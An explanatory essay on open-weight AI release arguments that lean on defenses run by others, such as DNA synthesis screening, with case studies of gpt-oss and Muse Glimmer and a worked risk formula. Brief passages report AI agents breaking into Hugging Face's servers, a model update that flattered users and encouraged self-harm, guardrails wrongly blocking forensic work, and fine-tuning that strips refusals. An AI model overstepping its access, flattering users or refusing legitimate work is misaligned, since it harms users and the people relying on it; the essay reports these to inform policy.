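# Open-weight AI release arguments that rely on defenses the developer does not control

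## Open weights, safety cases and defenses held by others

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released open-weight models. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and the public reaches it through an app or a programming interface.

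Once the weights are out, the developer can't see who uses them or take them back. A developer that wants to publish a capable model therefore needs a release argument, which is its reasoning, formal or not, that publishing the weights is acceptably safe. That argument often relies partly on what other people do. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, governments control access to dangerous pathogens, online platforms take down abusive material, and software maintainers fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. Each of these is an outside defense, a safeguard that reduces the harm from a model but is run by someone other than the model's developer. The company, agency or person that runs it is its holder. People disagree about how much a release argument can rely on safeguards that the developer neither runs nor can repair.

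Open weights are not quite the same as open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

The case for publishing weights is serious. Open models are often cheaper, and researchers can examine them in ways that closed models don't permit. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, conceded "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The article also reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models,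 Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on some closed ones misclassified the forensic work as an attack.

### The controls that end with release

With a closed model, every request passes through systems that the developer controls. The developer can look for misuse, check who its customers are, ban accounts, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, recently found people using it in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological AI, states that monitoring turns static safeguards into ongoing ones for models that remain under the developer's control.

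None of this is available for a copy running on someone else's hardware. A developer can ship filters with the weights, but users can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Licence terms may not prevent the uses they forbid. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open models although the licence prohibited this.

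Developers of open-weight models also cannot update or recall copies that others have downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse the release of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* mentions halting downloads, which slows the spread, and offering a safer replacement so that the old model falls out of use sooner. These are weaker substitutes, because neither affects a copy that someone has already saved and means to keep.

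The safeguards built into the weights, chiefly the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, are released with them. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a modest amount of this fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but raises concern about the few who are highly motivated.

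*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights is misdirected, because safety training can be removed from closed models too. It cites an experiment in which researchers did this to both an open model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own paid service for less than 20 cents. The paper is right that the technique works on both kinds of model, but its case against restricting open weights is less convincing. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the jobs customers submit or shut the service down, while a developer that has published its weights can do neither.

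The only safeguards the developer of an open-weight model can count on controlling are those it builds in before release. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less hazardous knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover. The UK AI Security Institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found filtering more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defenses added after training, without a significant loss of performance. Other results are less consistent. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation did not work when researchers applied it to gpt-oss, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that fine-tuning can partly restore the missing capability. The institute concludes that no current method offers a hard guarantee of safety, so some risk is left to defenses outside the developer's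 control.

### How capable the published models are

The risk from open-weight models depends partly on how far they lag behind frontier models, the most advanced available. RAND, an American policy research institute, studied several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its work on AI and biology, said in an interview with RAND that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was cheap and, in her word, "trivial", and she judged that many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards. She cautioned that nobody has a good way to test an attack from end to end, so her team and others rely on what she calls snapshots of where a model might help.

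OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. When scores cluster this closely near expert level, the test can't distinguish the models very well, so the small gap probably understates somewhat how far the open model trails the closed one. The scores also mean that the open model was already close to the experts on that test.

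The gap across AI capabilities in general is wider, though still short. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. They measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For instance, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5.

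Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly since October 2025. The uncertainty on a single score is large (Kimi K2.6's could be anywhere from 148 to 159), so a change from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a UK government analysis that put the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

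Judging by the recent record, an ability that a closed developer now controls through monitoring and account bans will be available in downloadable models within months. The danger depends on the ability. Guerra told Axios that AI in biology was advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

### What a safety case is

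Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases, and AI developers have borrowed the idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It has a claim, an argument for it, evidence for the argument's steps, and assumptions.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with considerable knowledge of virology. The developer claims that publishing them will not appreciably raise the chance that someone without laboratory training causes an outbreak. It argues that the model supplies only information, even with its refusals removed, and that anyone acting on that information would have to order synthetic DNA from a supplier, who would notice. As evidence, the developer offers tests in which its own staff removed the safeguards and measured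 what the model could then do, along with published results on how often suppliers catch test orders. It assumes that suppliers will keep screening at least that well and that the buyer has no other source of DNA.

This safety case relies on screening by DNA suppliers, which is an assumption about the model's setting. Work on the model can't make that screening more reliable. Published weights don't change, so a test result continues to apply to them, although people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights through better prompting or by connecting them to tools. Screening results describe only certain companies on the dates they were tested. If those companies later cut back on screening, the developer of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the product. An open-weight developer's safety case would no longer hold, but the model would still be in circulation.

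Some release arguments rest instead on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and information already allow. OpenAI made this kind of argument in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Many releases come with very little argument. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights and reviewed 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. There is also no agreed standard for developers to meet. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Developers who release models this way may well be assuming that outsiders will supply defenses, but they haven't written that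 assumption down where a critic could check it.

### From a model's output to harm

Information from a model is "one small step" on a long pathway, as Guerra told RAND. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The path can be divided into five stages for placing defenses: information, materials, production, use and response.

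The model contributes most directly at the information stage, where the developer has its own safeguards and others also hold some controls. Pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies keep much of their biological data and many of their design tools private. Guerra told Axios that she is more concerned about the open tools and data from universities and research institutes. Sites that host models can also refuse to carry versions that someone has altered for harmful purposes.

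Release arguments about biology usually rely most on the materials stage because it contains a chokepoint, a step that most routes to a harm must pass through and that only a few suppliers or authorities control. Suppliers can check orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before making or shipping anything, a practice called synthesis screening. Governments restrict who may hold dangerous pathogens.

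Production is different because the barrier is mostly skill. Laboratory work is hard and beginners fail at it, but nobody maintains this barrier or could strengthen it if it began to weaken. A model that is good at troubleshooting experiments can directly lower this barrier, which is why gpt-oss-120b's scores on laboratory knowledge matter more than a score for textbook recall would.

At the stage of use, police and intelligence services may detect a plot. After an attack, health agencies can spot the outbreak and treat people, and investigators can trace the source. An actor who expects investigators to identify it also has a reason not to start. Guerra thinks this deterrence might slow a state weapons program, which model safeguards alone would not do.

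In August 2026, RAND published a strategy of nine mitigations spread along this path (RAND, 2026). Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one expands screening of products and customers, three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response, and two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. Monitoring can cover an open-weight model only when a company hosts it for others. Guerra also described today's safeguards as fragmented and "not designed to work together", and RAND found that several of the nine mitigations lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The defenses that a release argument can rely on in 2026 are much weaker than those in the strategy.

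Other harms require fewer steps after the model produces its output. A cyberattack needs a flaw in the target's software but no materials from a supplier, so the main outside defense is the maintainer who patches the flaw before anyone uses it. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These images are harmful as soon as they are produced, and platforms can only limit how far they spread. A developer of an image model can therefore cite far fewer outside defenses than a developer concerned mainly with biological risks.

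The holders of these defenses have obligations, some of them legal, to customers, fellow members of a trade group, regulators or the public. None of the commitments in the table was made to an AI developer.

| Outside defense | Holder | What the holder has undertaken | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managed access to sensitive biological data and tools | Companies, universities, databases | Varies; access rules for human genome data are the precedent Guerra cites | People whose data they hold; approved users |
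| Synthesis screening | DNA and RNA suppliers | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group, agree to follow a common screening protocol | Fellow members; governments where law or funding rules add a duty |
| Controls on dangerous pathogens | Governments and licensed laboratories | Laboratories must meet legal conditions on security and access | The licensing state |
| Moderation | Online platforms and sites that host models | Their own terms of service; EU law also obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks | Users; regulators |
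| Software patching | Commercial vendors and volunteer maintainers | Vendors often promise support for a set period; most open-source licences disclaim any warranty | Paying customers; for volunteers, usually nobody |
| Disease surveillance and outbreak response | Public-health agencies | Duties under national law; states party to the International Health Regulations must report potential international emergencies | The public; the World Health Organization |

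## How release decisions have relied on outside defenses

The main ways a developer can use outside defenses to argue for release are to claim that a later step will stop the people its model has helped, that the model adds little to what they could already do, or that society will adapt before the model causes serious harm. Published arguments often mix these claims. Writing out the premises behind each claim makes it easier to see which premises the developer can test and which depend on someone else's work.

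### Three arguments and their premises

In the lists below, "(holder)" marks a premise that depends mainly on whoever runs the outside defense. The later-barrier argument accepts that a model may be knowledgeable and places the main obstacle further along the path to harm:

1. The model supplies only information and advice.
2. Anyone who wants to cause the harm must also complete a later step, such as obtaining synthetic DNA.
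3. The defense at that step stops most of the people who attempt it. (holder)
4. The model does not help them get past that defense.
5. So publishing the weights adds little risk.

A developer can examine what its model supplies and try to test whether the model helps with the later step that the outside defense guards. But the developer may not know how that defense works, so a realistic test needs the cooperation of whoever controls it.

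The small-addition argument compares the new model with what is already available:

1. Existing models, tools and publications already let people do most of what the new model would let them do.
2. Existing defenses keep the risk from those sources tolerable. (holder)
3. The same defenses will cope with whatever the new model adds. (holder)
4. So the risk will still be tolerable after the release.

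A developer can also argue for release without relying on outside defenses. If a new model can do nothing that published models can't, releasing it adds little risk, even if DNA suppliers check no orders. But this argument can't establish that the existing risk was tolerable.

The adaptation argument is about timing:

1. People will need time to learn how to do serious harm with the model.
2. Defenders could put adequate protection in place within that time.
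3. They will in fact do so. (holder)
4. Any harm in the meantime will be tolerable.
5. So the developer can publish now.

Relying on defenders to respond after release requires the most trust, because the defense may be only a plan when the weights come out, with no record to examine. The argument is more plausible where defenders respond routinely, as software maintainers do when they issue patches, than where a response would need new laws or laboratories.

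### Marginal risk, step by step

A method for making the small-addition argument properly comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors, who included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, adapted it from threat modeling, a practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst goes through six steps for each kind of misuse:

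1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Describe how society already defends against it. This covers technical defenses such as spam filters and legal ones such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, taking the existing risk and defenses into account.
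5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the new risk, by building new defenses or changing old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The step on existing defenses can change the answer considerably. Open models can write phishing emails, for example, but email filters already look for phishing and may catch it whether a person or a model wrote it. In that case the model adds to a problem that someone is already handling. But an existing defense can be inadequate. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which could overwhelm the police even though the law against it is clear. An analyst therefore has to ask whether anyone is responsible for the defense and how much more work they could take on.

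They worked through two cases in full, and the results were very different.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Individuals, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must cover them all | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women |
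| Existing defenses | Layered security, defenders' own scans, payments for reporting flaws | Social media platforms can remove images; a nonprofit coordinates removal across platforms |
| Marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding at this with open models | Fine-tuned open models can target a specific person and need little expertise; real victims exist |
| Ease of further defense | Defenders can use the same models to improve their own tools | Stopping the spread of the models is generally not feasible; action against tailored models and the images is |
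| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Models already released will stay in use; offenders can move to anonymous or encrypted services |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws and considerable risk from altered images. The low estimate for software assumes that defenders will continue to have better tools than attackers and will pay to use them. It also dates from early 2024, when models were much worse at finding flaws. The method's main strength is that it states its assumption explicitly, so critics can check whether it still holds.

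They also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models have increased the risk. The same standard should apply to developers. A release argument that leaves out existing defenses can't show on its own that the risk is low. The method has no rule for which side should get the benefit of the doubt while the evidence is missing.

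The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. The method can identify groups that need to work together, such as model developers and social media platforms, but it "does not automatically bring about the coordination of these actors". A developer could complete all six steps and rely heavily on a platform's moderators without ever having spoken to them.

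The US government took a similar approach when it studied open weights in 2024. In the *Public Safety* chapter of the resulting report, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that information on designing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "may not be the highest barrier" to developing them. Someone would still need expertise and laboratory equipment to produce an agent. NTIA added that the ease of getting materials, people's incentives and existing legal prohibitions also determine how much of a threat open models introduce.

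NTIA began a later-barrier argument but didn't complete it. The agency listed the other barriers and called on experts to assess open models in the context of the whole process of making a weapon, but it didn't estimate how many people any barrier stops. On cyberattacks, it said a larger volume of attacks might exceed what law enforcement could handle, and it considered the marginal risk uncertain.

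NTIA also relied on its view that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with these weapons than public information on the internet. That premise has since weakened. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Once the best models might give real help, an argument for publishing models of that kind has to rely more on the later barriers, whose strength NTIA had left for others to measure.

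### OpenAI and gpt-oss

OpenAI documented its August 2025 release of gpt-oss in unusual detail. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), in addition to running its usual tests, the company asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

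The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, has a threshold called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create a known biological threat.

To answer these questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played the role of an attacker who has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for training models and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They further trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity exercises that require breaking into a system.

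The biology version did well on written questions but remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model that the company had placed below High. On OpenAI's own tests, the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. On external tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, it performed about as well as o3. In cybersecurity, training brought little improvement, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

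These results are fairly strong evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done with the model at the time, because OpenAI used its own best training methods and asked outside experts to criticize the design. The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent. But Wallace and colleagues list ways a real attacker might do better. Their training data were limited and their tools simple, and an attacker could try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

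OpenAI answered its second question with a small-addition argument. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. During testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, so OpenAI added them to the comparison. At least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly. The two new models had strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss during the review, although gpt-oss itself had not changed and no defense had improved.

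The comparison was probably unfavorable to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues gave the rival models neither the same hostile training nor the same tools. A rival might have scored higher if it had been trained the same way. They acknowledge that they considered only test scores, although a model that is easier to run or fine-tune could add risk at the same score. They also warn that developers should consider the absolute level of risk, since a series of small increases could eventually produce a dangerous model without any single release standing out.

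Outside defenses have played only a small part in release decisions. OpenAI wrote that "other stakeholders will also make and implement their own decisions" about keeping systems built on gpt-oss safe. It was referring to businesses and developers who use the model in their products, who can't protect anyone from a person who runs it privately.

Wallace and colleagues made a more substantial assumption in the cybersecurity section. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve three quarters of the professional-level exercises. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts privately, for instance when searching public code for flaws. But Wallace and colleagues thought the number would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. This is a small-scale later-barrier argument, because it depends on the system's operators noticing hundreds of failed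 attempts. Wallace and colleagues didn't test whether operators would notice.

They have no comparable argument for biology. The test scores behind both of OpenAI's answers would have been the same whether DNA suppliers screened every order or none. This made the decision less vulnerable to other parties' failures, but the approach works only while models remain below High or have close equivalents already in circulation. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, including investment in "technologies that make society more resilient".

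### Meta's framework and Muse Glimmer

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the company's policy on catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Meta has stated that the policy applies to both open and closed releases. Meta identifies outcomes it wants to prevent, writes threat scenarios that could lead to them, and tests how much a model without safeguards would contribute to each scenario. If releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, Meta rates it high risk and will release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

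Meta recognizes that the path to a catastrophe involves "numerous external elements beyond the Frontier AI model itself". Its cybersecurity threshold includes one of these elements, ordinary corporate security, because its first scenario concerns a damaging attack on an organization with "security practices that are typical for that class of environment". If typical security got worse, a model could move from moderate to high risk without any change to its weights. To detect this, Meta would have to reassess organizations' security as well as the model.

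The biological scenarios contain no comparable standard. One describes a well-resourced group of skilled people who "can procure and scale up production" of a dangerous agent. How hard procurement is depends on how careful suppliers and regulators are, which the scenario doesn't specify. Two analysts who agreed about a model's abilities could therefore rate it differently if they disagreed about how careful DNA suppliers are.

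Meta also limits the framework to "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could currently bring about at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or at the same cost, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI. OpenAI's baseline for gpt-oss included rival open models. Meta's is stricter because it excludes all general-purpose AI, so a company applying it can't dismiss a danger on the grounds that a competitor's model has already created it.

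That strictness applies to choosing which outcomes to study, but the critical rating, the most serious one, returns to a weaker comparison. A model can receive this rating if its release would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique of the earlier version, the Center for AI Policy asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack when another model would enable it too. If it doesn't, two companies could each point to the other's model, and neither model would be rated critical. The current version partly addresses this problem because a model that only contributes substantially to a scenario can still be rated high, and that rating already blocks release without safeguards.

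In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Meta explains in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that Glimmer isn't "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the larger model Meta derived it from. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower risk for chemistry and biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. It tested only for chemistry and biology, and inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark's.

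*Muse Glimmer 30B*, published by Unsloth, a company that repackages models for local use, includes a copy of the card with the full results. On a virology troubleshooting test, Glimmer scored 37.0%, compared with 33.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, 43.5% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 48.0% for Moonshot's much stronger Kimi K3. Meta concluded that Glimmer was roughly in line with models of its size and below larger open ones, and so was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release".

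This is another small-addition argument without the holders' premises, and it is reasonable but incomplete. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six tests that Meta reports. But on questions about laboratory protocols, it trailed by only 1.7 points and outscored both models of its own size. It can also run on far cheaper equipment than larger models need, and Wallace and colleagues warned that test scores would miss this kind of difference. If many more people can run a model privately, the release may add more risk than a comparison of scores suggests.

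Meta also tested Glimmer for help with the "bottlenecks that would otherwise deter or limit the success of real-world threat actors". This is close to the test that the later-barrier argument requires, which is whether the model gets people past the obstacles that normally stop them. But Meta doesn't name the bottlenecks in the card and refers readers to its report on Muse Spark for the method, so a reader can't tell from the card alone whether they include obtaining DNA, or whether Meta assumed that any particular supplier or agency would do its job. Meta recommends that businesses deploy Glimmer with additional guardrails but, like OpenAI's remark about stakeholders, this does nothing about someone who wants to cause harm.

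Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the high-risk category before safeguards were added. It added several layers of protection and released Muse Spark inside its own assistant, Meta AI, where it could keep them in place. On 10 August 2026, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* reported that Meta had promised to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks.

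If version 1.2 is at least as capable in biology, the comparison that justified Glimmer will not be enough. Meta's framework would require safeguards that Meta had "defined, implemented and validated", and anyone with the weights could train away the model's refusals. Meta could try to show that filtering the training data had removed the dangerous knowledge. Otherwise it would have to rely openly on later barriers run by others, such as DNA suppliers. The framework's wording fits safeguards that a developer builds itself much better than safeguards it expects others to run.

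Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long essay on AI with the Glimmer release. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes his phrase "balance of power as the foundation of safety". If he means that people with capable AI will protect themselves from others who have it, this is a form of the adaptation argument. It may suit cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw for an attacker or for the person who has to fix it. It suits biology less well, because access to the model an attacker used doesn't by itself make a hospital or a DNA supplier better protected.

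### The dispute over where defenses belong

The most principled case for relying on outside defenses is that they are the right place to stop many kinds of misuse, whatever developers do. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They put more weight on the possibility that access to information might not be a major barrier to such an attack, so that "stronger interventions might lie downstream", after someone has used the model. A good email filter continues to work when a new model comes out, but a refusal built into one company's model doesn't prevent misuse of other models.

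Critics object that the necessary defenses in biology are not yet in place. RAND's Steph Guerra has called the current safeguards fragmented, and in many places the law doesn't require DNA suppliers to screen. On this view, a developer that relies on later barriers is relying on defenses that should exist but don't yet, and people could die before they do.

For a rough estimate of the possible harm, consider a pandemic that kills 30 million people, near the upper estimates for COVID-19. Suppose companies publish models that can significantly help amateurs with biological weapons, and this raises the annual chance of such a pandemic by a third of a percentage point. The expected toll is about 100,000 deaths a year (30 million × 0.0033). If each death counts as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To outweigh this damage economically, publishing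 the weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than selling access to the same models would.

The estimate compares a world in which companies publish such models with one in which nobody does and the developers of closed models guard them well. It assumes that DNA screening and other biological defenses stay roughly as they are. It depends most on how many people would both want to start a pandemic and have at least some of the competence required, and nobody has good data on that. If the added chance were a thirtieth of a percentage point, the expected toll would fall to 10,000. If a well-publicized first attack inspired imitators, the expected toll could be much higher than 100,000.

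Defenders of release can reasonably reply that few people seem to be trying to kill as many others as possible, since terrorists already have simpler ways to cause mass casualties and seldom use them. Defenders can also point out that no single developer can stop all the others from publishing. If comparable weights are already available, holding back one more model saves only a small part of the 100,000 lives, and the outside defenses will be necessary anyway.

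But although the need for those defenses is a reason to build them, it doesn't show that they will be ready when the weights are released. The first company to release such a model also can't reply that comparable models are already available, and its decision sets the baseline for the rest. In Kapoor and colleagues' own example of altered images, the models were released before defenses were adequate. Platforms could remove the images and a nonprofit was coordinating the work, but the added harm was considerable and the models could not be recalled. For a model that really can help amateurs make a biological weapon, the objection seems stronger than the reply. The calculation doesn't apply to weaker models such as gpt-oss or Glimmer, because its starting assumption is false for them.

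Even someone who accepts an estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from misuse might not campaign against release. Outside research on open models might reduce the chance that people later lose control of far more powerful AI, and open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. If the later danger is large enough, reducing it modestly could outweigh a severe toll from misuse. This argument depends on a high estimate of the later danger and little confidence that governments and companies will otherwise handle it well. It is also less persuasive if researchers can do most of the same work with smaller models, because companies could release those and withhold the most capable ones.

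A developer that relies on other people's defenses is still responsible for helping them. A company planning to release a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons can remove virology from the training data and campaign for laws that require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Wallace and colleagues called for investment in society's resilience, but OpenAI didn't make the release of gpt-oss conditional on that investment.

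## How to calculate what an outside defense contributes

A developer who argues that later barriers will stop most attackers is making a claim about quantities, and a short formula shows which ones matter. The harm to expect in a year is the number of capable attempts, multiplied by the share that get past each defense, multiplied by the harm from each success:

H = N × q₁ × q₂ × … × D

N is the number of capable attempts, those that would succeed if no outside defense stopped them. Each q is the pass-through rate of one defense, the share of capable attempts that it fails to stop. D is the average harm per successful attempt. With 10 capable attempts a year and a single defense whose pass-through rate is 28%, an average of 2.8 attempts a year succeed. The numbers in this example and all the worked examples below are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

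Someone who can't do the laboratory work doesn't count toward N. A model that teaches that person the missing skills raises N, even if it doesn't help with ordering DNA.

Risk analysts already use versions of this formula. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the expected number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also separates the number of attackers from the number of attacks each makes per year.

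Clymer and colleagues wrote about closed models, whose safeguards protect people by making attackers spend time evading them. An attacker who has the weights can evade such safeguards in almost no time. That leaves what Clymer and colleagues call societal mitigations, which lower either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the harm if it does. For example, DNA screening lowers a chance of success (a q in the formula), and a stock of vaccines lowers the harm (D).

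A defense's contribution is the expected harm without it minus the expected harm with it. If DNA screening is the only defense and lets 28% of attempts through, it prevents 7.2 successes out of 10 attempts. If another defense already stops 90% of attempts, adding screening cuts the expected successes from 1 to 0.28, so it prevents only 0.72. A developer therefore can't calculate how much safety screening adds without knowing what other defenses an attacker faces.

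### Which supplier, and how many tries

For the first example, suppose that 80% of DNA suppliers screen their orders and that each supplier that screens catches 90% of dangerous orders. Both figures are adapted from 2030 targets in the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), not from measurements. If a buyer places one dangerous order with a randomly chosen supplier, screening has a 72% chance of stopping it (0.8 × 0.9), so the pass-through rate is 28%.

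Of those 28 percentage points, 20 come from suppliers that don't screen and 8 from dangerous orders that screeners miss. The pass-through rate would fall to 20% if the suppliers that already screen caught every dangerous order, and to 10% if all suppliers screened as well as those suppliers do now.

A buyer who knows which supplier doesn't screen gets through every time. If a quarter of capable buyers knew this, the overall rate would be 46% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.28). This helps explain a disagreement about how much partial screening is worth. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist from inside the DNA industry, warns that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work, which is true when buyers know which provider that is. The Institute for Progress rightly rejects this weakest-link view for cases where attackers can't tell who screens.

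Buyers can also try again. If a failed order has no consequences and the tries are independent, a buyer who makes three random tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. Because N counts attempts to cause harm and not individual orders, q for this buyer is 63%. A test that reports how many single orders got through would make the defense look much stronger than it is against a persistent buyer.

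Repeated tries also make partial coverage less valuable. The table keeps the 90% catch rate and changes only the share of suppliers that screen.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of stopping a buyer who tries once | Chance of stopping a buyer who tries three times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 37% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% |

The Institute for Progress describes a similar pattern in a more detailed model that also accounts for deterrence and arrests. Moving from 10% to 20% coverage made little difference, but protection improved rapidly once coverage passed 50–60%. Retries alone can produce a curve of this general shape.

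### More attempts against the same defense

If a release triples the number of capable attempts from 10 to 30 a year while suppliers' screening stays the same, expected successes rise from 2.8 to 8.4 a year. To keep the risk at its old level, the pass-through rate would have to fall from 28% to about 9%.

Getting the rate down to 9% would be difficult. If only 80% of suppliers screen, 20% of attempts get through even if the screening is flawless. If all suppliers screen and catch 90% of attempts, 10% get through, which is slightly too high. Coverage of 96% with a catch rate of 95% would be enough. For the small-addition argument to hold if attempts tripled, existing defenses would have to improve by about this much.

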